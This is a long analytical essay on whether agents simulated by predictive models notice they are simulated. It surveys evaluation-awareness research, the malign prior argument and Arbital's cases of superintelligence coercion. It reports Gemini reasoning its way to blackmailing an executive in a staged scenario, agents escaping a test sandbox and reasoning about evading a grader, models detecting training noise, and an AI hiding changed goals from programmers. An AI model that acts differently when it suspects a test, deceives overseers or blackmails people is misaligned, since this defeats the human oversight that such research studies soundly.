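Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. Needham and colleagues (2025) first measured it systematically in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

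In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. One question was whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model outscored its older ones, so later models may well score higher still.

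The models also raise many false alarms. In a separate experiment, six models judged real transcripts from all six of them and answered "test" about half the time. If a model calls half of all real conversations tests, then by the likelihood-ratio argument, its verdict of "test" can at most double the odds of a test. The models judged partly by style, since all six found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes an extreme false alarm. When asked to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI, Gemini 3 Pro treated the events as fiction in its reasoning, apparently because they took place in 2025.

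In these experiments the model judges a transcript from outside, and nobody asks the people in the transcript what they think. A model could classify every transcript correctly and still write an adviser who never doubts that she is in her office. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognize a test when asked is unlikely to recognize one unprompted.

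### Recognising, saying and acting

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. These do not always occur together in language models, much as an agent model can represent the predictor without noticing it, or notice it without influencing it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs that they recognize tests. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The researchers calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two, then measured where other prompts fell along that difference.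 In every model, at the best layer, this measure separated test questions from real users' messages with a score above 0.7.

The models' answers seldom mentioned being tested. Each model answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, and at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no suspicion. The correlation between the internal measure and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19. But when the researchers pushed a network's activity towards the "evaluator" side, its answers mentioned tests more often, so the internal difference can affect what a model writes.

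Test questions also differ from ordinary messages in style, and the internal measure may partly reflect that. The measure shows that the network represents something that separates tests from real use, but not that it believes somebody is testing it. Heidari and colleagues could examine earlier versions of the two Olmo models, and they found the same distinction before any training as an assistant. At that stage the network does not yet play a regular character, so this recognition is best credited to the predictor.

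Whether recognition changes behaviour seems to depend on the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one experiment in which adding or removing passages expressing suspicion in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another experiment, on open models, the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on their answers.

Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports a stranger pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran it 400 times on tasks where a goal conflicted with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data are missing. They ran it 60 times on a number-guessing game that it could win by opening the file containing the answer. In another 100 runs, it played Alex, an AI at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle,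 is having an affair and is about to wipe Alex. Another model then read Gemini's reasoning and rated whether Gemini had realized the situation was staged.

Gemini often behaved unethically even in runs where it reasoned that the scene was artificial, at a rate only slightly below its overall rate. Its behaviour varied more with the purpose it attributed to the scene. It misbehaved less when it interpreted the scene as a trap or a safety test, and more when it interpreted it as a puzzle or a role-play. In one run it called Alex's predicament "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was to blackmail Kyle. Google DeepMind points out that these associations do not show that the interpretation caused the behaviour.

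Gemini could recognize that a scene was artificial and still misclassify a safety test as a puzzle. An emulated adviser could make the same kind of mistake. If she concluded that she was simulated, she might decide that she was in a training exercise or a game, and never think of the council. Her answer would then be a poor forecast of the living adviser's, but it would not be an attempt to get a new bridge.

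Gemini's reasoning also gives a rare hint about who did the noticing. One passage reads, "Let's lean into the AI using this as leverage." "The AI" is Alex, and the sentence is a plan for what Alex will do, like a novelist's plan for a scene. On that reading, the suspicion belongs to whatever is writing Alex, and Alex can blackmail Kyle without doubting that Kyle exists. The researchers disagreed about whether this passage showed role-play.

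### Flaws and realism in the scene

*Conditioning Predictive Models* predicted that simulated people would notice inaccuracies in a simulation, and AI agents have done so. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), language models watched over a simulated crew and its life-support equipment. In early runs, they worked out that the setting was a simulation. On the first watch, all the equipment readings were zero because the equipment had never run, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Other signs were sensor clocks that counted from zero and crew members who briefly vanished from their compartments.

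The researchers fixed these faults and then analysed 672 runs. Only three of the agents' reports contained the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated", and none of those three included a claim that the agent was in a simulation. This fits the argument that noticing depends on flaws in the surroundings. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models that Heidari and colleagues studied also wrote very little about a difference that their networks represented.

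In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how realistic their tests were. In these tests, one model plays the users and the computer system around a second model, to see whether the second model misbehaves. The first model drafted four versions of each step and revised each twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then picked the most realistic version.

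Afterwards they showed the tested model a transcript of the test beside one of real use and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the test half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test in 10% of pairs before the revisions and 26% after them. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it in 14% of pairs before and 23% after. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at only 2% and 1%, and both rates rose by five percentage points. After the revisions, the models also voiced suspicion less often during the tests. Even the revised tests were far from convincing to models that could compare them with real use, but an emulated adviser would never be able to make that comparison.

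Making the tests more realistic also moved them further from what the researchers had set out to test. The question itself can make a scene implausible, as when people ask a predictor about a world in which a one-in-a-million number came up. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce suspicion of the environment, but suspicion of the task may be unavoidable. Some dangers arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI systems, so a model given such work has reason to suspect a test.

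All these experiments changed the agent's surroundings but not the agent. They support the claim that rough surroundings reveal that a scene is artificial, but they cannot show whether a more detailed agent would notice more.

### Noise in the network

The rust that moves and the sensor that reads zero are both evidence from the content of a scene. An agent model might also detect evidence from its substrate, the machinery that runs it, and a perfect copy of the adviser's office would not hide this evidence.

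In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero (2026) tested whether eight open models could notice disturbances to their own internal activity. They disturbed each model's activity while it read a sentence, without changing the sentence itself. One disturbance was dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside the network to zero and scales up the rest. Developers sometimes use dropout in training to make what a network learns more robust, then switch it off when the network goes into use. The other disturbance was Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every number.

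In the easiest task, the model read two sentences and had to say which one had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were right every time. To check that the models weren't just picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked questions such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered these correctly at strengths where they could find the disturbance.

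When a model saw only one sentence and had to say whether anything had disturbed it, false alarms were fairly rare, at 12.6% or less. At the highest disturbance strengths, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Naming the disturbance was much harder, and only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, got better at naming both kinds as the disturbance grew stronger. Given a choice between "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly recognised noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of the 50 pairs of unrelated labels tested, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. According to the models' technical manuals, none of the eight had met either disturbance in training.

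Fornasiere and colleagues worry about what they call training awareness. A model that could detect dropout might learn to behave differently in training than in use, regardless of the text it was given. They cite OpenAI's August 2026 reports on a cybersecurity test in which AI agents escaped from their test environment and kept hacking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While doing so, the agents reasoned about how to get past the test's grader.

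The result weakens the argument that the adviser has no evidence of being simulated if her scene is identical to a real one. That argument covers only what reaches her through her senses. If she could also feel dropout, she would have evidence that no living person has, and she would be much more likely to be simulated.

But the emulated adviser probably could not feel the disturbance. The models in the experiment answered as themselves, after being told to pay attention to how they were processing a sentence. The living adviser has no sense that detects dropout, so a faithful emulation would not have one either. A disturbance might make the emulation forget a figure or misread a line, and she would blame a bad night's sleep. The risk is that the emulation is unfaithful, and the network's own ability to detect the disturbance affects what the adviser says. More detail does not obviously increase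 that risk, because a network working out a three-line model's choice has the same ability and could let it affect the answer in the same way.

### Agents that misjudge their own next move

An agent that a predictor simulates can be wrong about itself even without any flaw or noise. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, choosing a heart first wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

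Suppose a predictor is trained on games by players who choose at random. A player who starts with a diamond wins only if the next two choices are also diamonds, which has a probability of 1/4. A player who starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, so twice as many winners start with a heart as with a diamond. If someone then asks the predictor to play as a winner would, it opens with a heart two-thirds of the time.

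This is a mistake, because after one diamond the only way to win is to choose two more, and the predictor would do that every time. It avoids the first diamond because the people it learned from usually failed to choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The simulated agent chooses as if someone less competent were going to make its later moves.

A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the predictor is already right about the players it has seen. What helps is training it on its own games. If π is the player's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action a in each state s, each round of training replaces the policy with

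πₖ₊₁(a | s) = P(a | s, win), for games played with πₖ

The new player chooses moves as the old player did in the games it won. In the card game, each round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games with finitely many states and moves, this process converges to an optimal policy, with no incoherence left in the limit, provided that the original players sometimes tried every move.

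They also trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it play as a winner. Over two rounds of training on its own games, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. The measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decrease only in the long run, but the experiment is weak support for the claim that a few rounds of training repair the fault.

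A related fault is that a predictor can treat its own output as evidence of what a simulated agent has seen. A predictor trained on traders with private information will learn that shares usually rise after a trader buys. If the predictor itself writes "buy", it will then predict that the price will rise, even though no one has seen any private information. Similarly, after writing that an emulated adviser distrusts the sensor, the predictor may treat her distrust as a sign that she had good grounds and continue as if she did. In a game where a network guessed a padlock's code, training on the network's own attempts cut the measured size of this fault from 1.39 to 0.18.

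These results show that detail does not guarantee self-knowledge. A predictor can describe every player in its data perfectly and still simulate an agent that is wrong about who will make its next move. Feedback from its own actions corrects the error, even if the agent never forms a belief about being simulated. Douglas and colleagues suggest leaving such errors in place as a safety measure, so that capable simulated agents stay mistaken about what they can affect.

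Research since then has found that models recognise tests more often as training goes on. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of tests in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues. They also cite a finding that reinforcement learning alone, a method that trains a model on its own attempts, led OpenAI's o3 to begin reasoning about how its work would be judged. In the larger Olmo model, Heidari and colleagues found at least a hint of suspicion in 0.9% of answers before assistant training and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. In the smaller one, the rate rose at the first stage of assistant training and then stopped rising. These studies measured suspicion of tests, not predictor-policy incoherence, so their results are consistent with the 2024 account but don't confirm it.

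### Deep and shallow characters

A direct test of the argument about detail would compare a shallow and a deep version of the same character and count how often each notices its situation. Researchers do vary how much they tell a language model about a character, but usually to see how lifelike the result is. *Point of Order* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the descriptions of speakers in civic meetings, models without special training gave generic replies. *Beyond Profile* (2025) went further than descriptions, training a model on the writings of the Chinese author Lu Xun and testing whether it matched his style and thought. Neither paper measured whether the character suspected anything about its situation.

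*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) came closer by varying both the character and what the model knew about its situation. One test was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person judges the length of a line after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, the open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group 83.3% of the time, often after stating the correct answer. Adding a sentence that described the character as warm and cooperative raised the rate to 96.7%. Two other models hardly reacted to the name alone.

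A single line about the situation thus changed one model's behaviour almost completely, which fits the view that coarse descriptions can be enough. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) similarly finds that the story around a task can override the character a prompt assigns. But Bose measured conformity rather than awareness, and his extra sentence changed the character's temperament without adding depth.

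Human volunteers usually do not know exactly what an experiment is for, but a language model used in their place may recognise the experiment and adapt its answers. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) calls this problem "experiment-awareness".

None of these studies isolates the effect of how detailed the agent model is. One obstacle is that the length of a description is a poor measure of that detail. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that a written profile stays the same in every situation and that the network generates the rest. A network might read a long interview with the adviser and still predict her with a simple rule, or read two lines and reproduce a whole train of thought.

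To isolate the effect of detail, an experiment would keep the adviser's knowledge and surroundings fixed and change only how much of her thinking the network carries out. In one version, the network would get her goals and beliefs and give her recommendation immediately. In the other, it would get the same information but first write out what she sees, remembers and infers. Even in the short version, the network might work through some of her reasoning without writing it out, so researchers would also have to check its internal activity for things like doubts about the sensor that were not in the input.

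Half the runs of each version would contain a planted flaw, such as the photograph in which the rust moves. Researchers would record whether the adviser voices suspicion and separately ask the network whether the scene is artificial. If the network spotted the flaw equally often in both versions but only the detailed adviser remarked on it, the character's ability to notice would depend on detail. In some runs, the researchers would also tell the network that the council will act on the forecast. If the short version then shifted towards replacement as much as the long one, influence would not depend on detail. If the adviser voiced suspicion in 5% of the short runs and 10% of the detailed ones, the researchers would need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

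They would also need a way to detect when the network's knowledge leaks into a character. The fourteenth-century farmer could serve as a test, since he has no concept of a computer. If he sees the same calf in two fields at once and says he is in a simulation, the idea has come from the network. If he says somebody has bewitched the calf, he has noticed the flaw himself.

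## The argument that ascribed optimization is enough

If the emulated farmer says that he is in a simulation, he is using the network's knowledge. A predictor's knowledge can also affect an agent's behavior less obviously, when the predictor uses it to work out what would serve the agent's goal. This can happen as easily with a two-line description of the agent as with an emulation, so some people think that ascribed optimization is dangerous at any level of detail.

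The argument starts with a coarse agent model, which states that the agent does, or usually does, whatever best serves her goal. To predict her action, the predictor has to work out what each option would lead to, and for this it needs a model of the world. The obvious one to use is its own, but the predictor then treats the agent as having all the information in that model, including how the released forecast will affect events. The action it predicts for her may therefore exploit the forecast, even though nobody gave her a belief about forecasts and the predictor did not reproduce her thinking.

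### Staging the evidence

Suppose the adviser wants the council to approve a new bridge. Approval is worth 10 to her. The council's staff ask the predictor how likely the old bridge is to close within ten years. The councillors trust the answer so completely that the probability of approval equals the released forecast. The predictor bases that forecast on photographs the adviser supplies. If she acts candidly, the forecast will be 0.4. She could instead stage the evidence by photographing only the worst joints. This would raise the forecast to 0.8, but the effort and risk would reduce her payoff by 1.

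If the predictor assumes that she doesn't know about the forecast, approval has the same probability in her eyes whatever she does. Candour is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her, and staging is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. With β at 1, the choice formula gives the probability of staging as

1 / (1 + exp(4 − 3)) ≈ 0.27

If the predictor works out the consequences from everything it knows, candour is still worth 4, but staging is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The probability becomes

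1 / (1 + exp(4 − 7)) ≈ 0.95

The two models of her have the same goal, the same degree of rationality and the same lack of detail. They differ only in whose knowledge they use to work out the consequences.

The 0.95 is a little too simple, because a predictor that expects staged photographs should not trust them. Suppose that honest photographs would look alarming for half of all bridges like this one, justifying a forecast of 0.8, and fairly sound for the other half, justifying 0.4. The adviser is tempted to stage photographs only for the second half. If she does so 95% of the time, alarming photographs justify a forecast of only about 0.61. Staging is then worth about 5 to her and its probability falls to 0.74, which makes the photographs slightly more credible again. The numbers settle at a staging probability of about 0.78 and a forecast of about 0.63, so she still gains from staging,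 but less than she would if the predictor trusted the photographs.

### How much rationality a predictor ascribes

A predictor can expect an agent to get what it wants without reproducing the agent's thinking. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People could not predict its moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards positions it ranked highly, so they could predict the result of its moves better than the moves themselves. A predictor might treat the adviser the same way, by assuming that she gets her bridge and then looking for the most likely way she could have got it. That search would cover every route the predictor knows of, including the one through its own forecast.

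People are much less reliable than Deep Blue, so a good predictor should ascribe less optimization to them. Language models have tended to ascribe too much. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's real choices in thousands of pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 against an even chance of $10. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. For people's real choices, the correlation was 0.48. For the smallest model tested, Llama-3-8B, it was 0.57, so the more capable model exaggerated more. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to what people had done.

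Those models are old, but newer ones may show the same pattern. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports recent findings that more capable models reason towards Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, and away from how people play. Teo's own results are less clear-cut. In a game where players pay into a shared pot and each does best by paying nothing, people paid in less as the rounds went by, while the language models' contributions stayed flat or rose, so the models were further than people from selfish optimization in that game.

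### Whose knowledge fills in the consequences

Dennett opens his essay with a tale by W. Somerset Maugham. A servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad, mistakes her start of surprise for a threat, and flees to Samarra. Death was surprised because she had an appointment with him in Samarra that night. A predictor that knew about the appointment, and assumed the servant knew too, would predict that he stays in Baghdad. The prediction would be wrong, because the servant acts on what he believes.

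Dennett guards against this mistake by ascribing only truths that the agent's own experience has made available. If the adviser has never had a chance to hear about the forecast, the forecast should not affect what the predictor expects her to do. However, Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality, which brings back some of the excluded knowledge because a perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Suppose the predictor ascribes to her only the belief that the council consults a forecasting system that reads her photographs. Unless the predictor also limits how far she reasons, it will ascribe to her the whole plan for staging them.

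Language models often write characters who use facts they have no way of knowing. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which a character cannot know a fact that the model can read, such as where two mechanics speaking Spanish have hidden a mirror. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang measured how much more often a character used its own scene's fact than the twin's. In 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character does not understand and 72 for speech it cannot hear. In one reply, a character said it couldn't understand a word, then mentioned the parking lot, a detail from the speech. Most of these models answered correctly when asked what the character could perceive.

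Hidden facts also affected what characters did. In four of the models, characters had to choose between two places to search, and moving the hidden object from one to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 percentage points. The adviser's case has the same structure, with the effect of the forecast in place of the hidden mirror. It would be harder for an outsider to detect, because a dishonest adviser might stage photographs for other reasons.

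But the leak is avoidable. Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely used hidden facts, although changing the prompt format raised the rate in one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0 to 21 points. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, gave models a psychological test in which people who know the truth tend to misjudge what someone with a false belief will do. GPT-5 showed no such bias and assigned nearly 100% probability to the action that fit the false belief.

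Sharing knowledge between characters may be the easier way to write them. *Is this the real life?* (2024) compared a single model that wrote both sides of a conversation using everyone's private information with separate models that were each given only one side's information. The single model's conversations flowed more naturally and met the characters' goals more often. A predictor that models many people at once resembles the single model in this respect. These results support the claim that coarse models can acquire the predictor's knowledge, but they don't show that this would happen in a capable predictor.

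### Distant superintelligences

The best-known version of the argument concerns aliens. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* advises against letting an AI think about alien civilizations that might have built superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. One danger it lists is that the AI simulates a hostile superintelligence so thoroughly that the simulated mind breaks out. Another is mindcrime, the creation of conscious beings inside a computation, where they may suffer. Both require a detailed emulation. The page lists blackmail and coercion separately, and neither obviously requires one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly distinguishes the modelling of distant superintelligences from adversaries that an AI models internally and that break out of their confinement.

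In the blackmail case, the AI considers what a superintelligence that wants only paperclips would do. It concludes that the superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. The AI could reach that conclusion by starting with a one-line description of the superintelligence's goal and working out for itself how to achieve that goal.

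Coercion works through the AI's beliefs about where it is. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an AI whose goals refer to the causes of its inputs, such as doing what the programmers typing its commands really want. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of AIs like this one, and no copy can tell that it is a copy. As with the adviser's 99 emulations, an AI that expects 99,999 copies for every original will be 99.999% sure that it is a copy. It will then conclude that its commands most probably come from the superintelligence, which can decide what the "programmers" want.

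The superintelligence does not have to send anything to Earth, because, as Arbital points out, the local AI's own model of the superintelligence does the immediate harm. Arbital adds that the superintelligence would prefer the AI to expect the copies without anyone having to run them. The AI might expect them because of logical decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it determined the result of every computation that mirrors its reasoning, including other agents' predictions of it. A superintelligence that reasons this way would choose whether to run copies as if that choice controlled what the local AI predicts. The local AI can work this out and conclude that the copies probably exist.

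Arbital gives three conditions under which this would happen by default:

- The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, treating itself as part of the world.
- It expects distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- Its goals are of a kind that somebody can redirect by changing what it believes about its surroundings.

None of the conditions mentions an emulation. The other page adds that an agent is safe from these dangers to the extent that it cannot model a dangerous mind or consider logical decision theories. That could mean a very crude model of the superintelligence is harmless, because the agent would learn too little from it about what the superintelligence would do. Getting from "it wants paperclips" to a policy of copying AIs on other worlds takes long reasoning, which might come to resemble the superintelligence's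 own. So the case for coercion without emulated thought is less clear than the adviser's, where the predictor only has to compare 4 with 7.

The idea began as a proposal for making a dangerous AI behave. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces it to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. The idea later appeared in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

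Christiano has argued against both kinds of danger. In a comment on Arbital's page, he called the simulation of a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He argued that it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a far better way to develop AI than whatever people were already doing. That could happen only if AI development on Earth had become extremely slow, which he thought would be a dead end for other reasons. He also thought that an AI with so much computing power would be reasoning about its own thinking, so its designers would already need it to judge its own robustness well. Someone replied that the worry is about an AI that is designed to use only a fraction of its power but contains something smaller and hostile that has no such limit.

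Christiano's answer on coercion, in *We can imagine two regimes* (2015), depends on how strongly the AI believes that it is a copy. If this belief causes only a few errors, people can limit the damage by correcting each one, though the same error might occur in many systems at once and last until somebody steps in. An AI that is 99.999% sure of being a copy could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano calls this a failure of learning, because the AI should have stopped expecting to be in a simulation after the hundredth time it turned out not to be.

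Yudkowsky replied that the belief might be true. A superintelligence could easily run a million copies of an early AI, and if it did, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave this one in place. Christiano answered that the mistake is counting oneself as equally likely to be any of the copies, and that calling such beliefs true or false already assumes too much philosophy. He added that an idealised learner such as AIXI, which weighs every computable way of predicting its inputs, would also give weight to methods that don't follow the simulation argument. He did not say how much weight, and allowed that such a learner might still put the probability of being simulated at 50% or 99.999%.

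For a predictor like Scientist AI, the third condition matters most. It is supposed to have no goals, so nobody could redirect them. Its forecasts could still go wrong if it believed that a superintelligence had chosen its data, as in the malign prior argument about simulated civilizations. The harm would then come from a false explanation of the data rather than from giving in to anybody.

### A correct prediction of somebody else

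A simple objection to the adviser's example is that it may contain no failure at all. If the living adviser knows how the council uses forecasts and is willing to deceive it, she probably will stage the photographs, and a prediction that she will is right. If she doesn't know, the correct probability is 0.27, and 0.95 is a mistake about her. In both cases, the living adviser is the only one who might deceive anyone, and nothing inside the predictor has acted on her behalf.

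Bengio and colleagues base their design on this distinction between predicting what agents do and choosing answers for their effects. Forecasting that somebody will lie is different from lying. The staging example therefore shows only that a coarse model can describe an agent who takes the forecast into account.

The objection is weaker when the predictor calculates consequences carelessly. The living game theorist makes her recommendation too late to affect the forecast. But forecasts are usually right, so if she recommends replacement, the forecast was probably high and the council has probably set aside money for the bridge she wants. If the predictor's choice formula counts that money as a benefit of recommending replacement, the predictor will give that recommendation a higher probability. The forecast then favours her goal in a way that her own choice never could, even though the predictor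 hasn't emulated any of her thinking. The predictor is still wrong about the living woman, and comparing its forecasts with what such people actually recommend would reveal the error.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are more worrying because they may involve no error. The deferential adviser recommends whatever the forecast makes likely, so both 0.9 and 0.1 come true once released. Suppose a contractor would profit from a new bridge, and the predictor models him only as someone who gets what he wants. A predictor that reasons from this outcome back to the forecast would settle on 0.9. The adviser would make that forecast come true, so training for accuracy would not correct it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the software's rule for choosing between such forecasts could be to pick the safer one. This keeps the contractor's goal out of the choice, as long as the rule does not rely on predictions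 that already favour him. If no forecast would stay accurate once released, the software can release one that comes close.

Something like blackmail also remains possible. If the contractor will sue unless the council approves the bridge, the council will learn this from an accurate forecast and may give in. In Arbital's case, the same system models the threat and gives in to it. Scientist AI only models the threat, but Bengio and colleagues note that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent, which could then respond to the threat.

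### Limiting knowledge or limiting detail

Limiting detail would not change the 0.95, because the model that produces it is already about as coarse as an agent model can be. Arbital likewise says that the behaviorist genie would need both an approved class of models for human minds and a separate way to detect and stop any attempt to model a distant civilization. It also lists "epistemic exclusion", building an AI that never learns about a chosen subject, as a different problem from restricting how closely the AI models minds. Excluding aliens might limit the AI very little, because nobody has seen any and the rest of its world model hardly depends on them. But the AI would have to avoid a question that naturally comes up in explaining why the sky seems empty.

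Limiting the knowledge the predictor ascribes to the adviser lowers the answer from 0.95 to 0.27. Zhang found that the same approach works on characters. When a program replaced each hidden event with only what the character could observe, the use of hidden facts fell from 60.7 percentage points to zero, and characters still used what they were allowed to know. Asking the models to do the filtering worked less well, because some listed hidden facts among those the character had perceived, and others also removed facts the character knew.

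Zhang's program had a record of what each character could see and hear, and a predictor has no such record for real people. It has to estimate whether the adviser knows about the forecast. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that she does, it should average the two cases:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.27 ≈ 0.47

Under a fixed assumption that no adviser knows about the forecast, the predictor would give 0.27 every time, even for advisers who do know and are very likely to cheat. That would be dangerous in a guardrail. A deceptive AI system may well know that a predictor is checking its proposals, and a predictor that couldn't ascribe that knowledge to it would underestimate how likely it is to stage its evidence. The restriction helps only when the agent doesn't know about the forecast.

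Withholding the forecast also works better on coarse models than on emulations. With a coarse model, the predictor can leave the forecast out of the calculation. But if an emulated adviser remembers reading in the newspaper that the council had bought a forecasting system, removing every mention of the forecast from her inspection report would not help.

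## Agents inside competing hypotheses: the malign prior argument

The adviser, whether coarse or emulated, is one part of a world model that the predictor takes to be correct. A predictor that is unsure which world model is correct has to weigh several hypotheses, some of which may contain agents. If these agents control what a hypothesis predicts, they can affect forecasts about unrelated things, such as the bridge. Christiano argued in 2016 that this would happen in an idealised predictor that favours short hypotheses, a claim that became known as the malign prior argument.

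### Averaging over hypotheses

A prior is the set of weights that a predictor gives its hypotheses before it sees any data. The Solomonoff prior is the one used in Solomonoff induction, the idealised method that Byrnes discussed, and it covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the probability that it gives to data x as

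ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ × σᵢ(x), where wᵢ = 2^(−K(i))

Here σᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i assigns to the data x, and wᵢ is its weight. K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that picks out hypothesis i, so each extra bit halves the weight, as in Scientist AI. When data arrive, the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) describes this update for the same prior.

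*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the method's predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. However, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computer can calculate the prior and that the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language. Changing the language changes the length of every program, though *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites theorems that limit the change to a constant.

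To answer a question, the predictor averages. If one hypothesis has weight w and gives an event probability p, and the others together give it r, then

forecast = w × p + (1 − w) × r

Since p is between 0 and 1, the hypothesis can move the forecast by at most w. If the other hypotheses give the old bridge a 0.4 chance of closing, a hypothesis with weight 0.01 can only move the forecast to between 0.396 and 0.406. To raise it to 0.8, a hypothesis would need a weight of at least two-thirds.

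A hypothesis also loses most of its weight if someone checks its prediction and finds it false. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.5 gives a 0.99 probability that the bridge will close, while the others still give 0.4. If the bridge stays open, the hypothesis drops from 0.5 to about 0.016. Agents inside a hypothesis therefore need a long run of good predictions before they can distort an important answer, and they can seldom distort a second one.

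### Detail against brevity

A more detailed hypothesis usually takes longer to describe, so it starts with less weight. Imagine two hypotheses about the council's advisers. The second is 10 bits longer, because it includes a rule for how advisers judge suspicious readings, and it predicts their recommendations better by 0.1 bit per observation. That means it typically gives about 7% more probability to what actually happens. After n observations, the odds in its favour are

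2^(0.1n − 10)

The hypothesis with the extra rule starts 1,024 to 1 behind, draws level after 100 observations and leads by 1,024 to 1 after 200. Its longer description lowers its odds only once, while its better predictions keep raising them as data arrives. If the extra rule didn't improve the predictions, the hypothesis would stay 1,024 to 1 behind however much data arrived.

These ten bits measure the length of a program, which may have little to do with how much happens when it runs. A few lines of code can state laws of physics and a starting point, and run until stars, planets and people appear. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so it gives such a program as much weight as any other of the same length. So a short description of a universe, unlike the three-line game theorist, may contain billions of people and every step of their thinking.

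### A civilization inside a short program

Christiano imagined an AI that uses the Solomonoff prior to predict a camera's data, and people who base large economic decisions on its predictions. These people want the AI to find a hypothesis that describes the laws of physics, picks out this camera from everything else in the universe, and specifies how the camera turns light into data. Picking out the camera takes many bits, so a competing hypothesis could be shorter.

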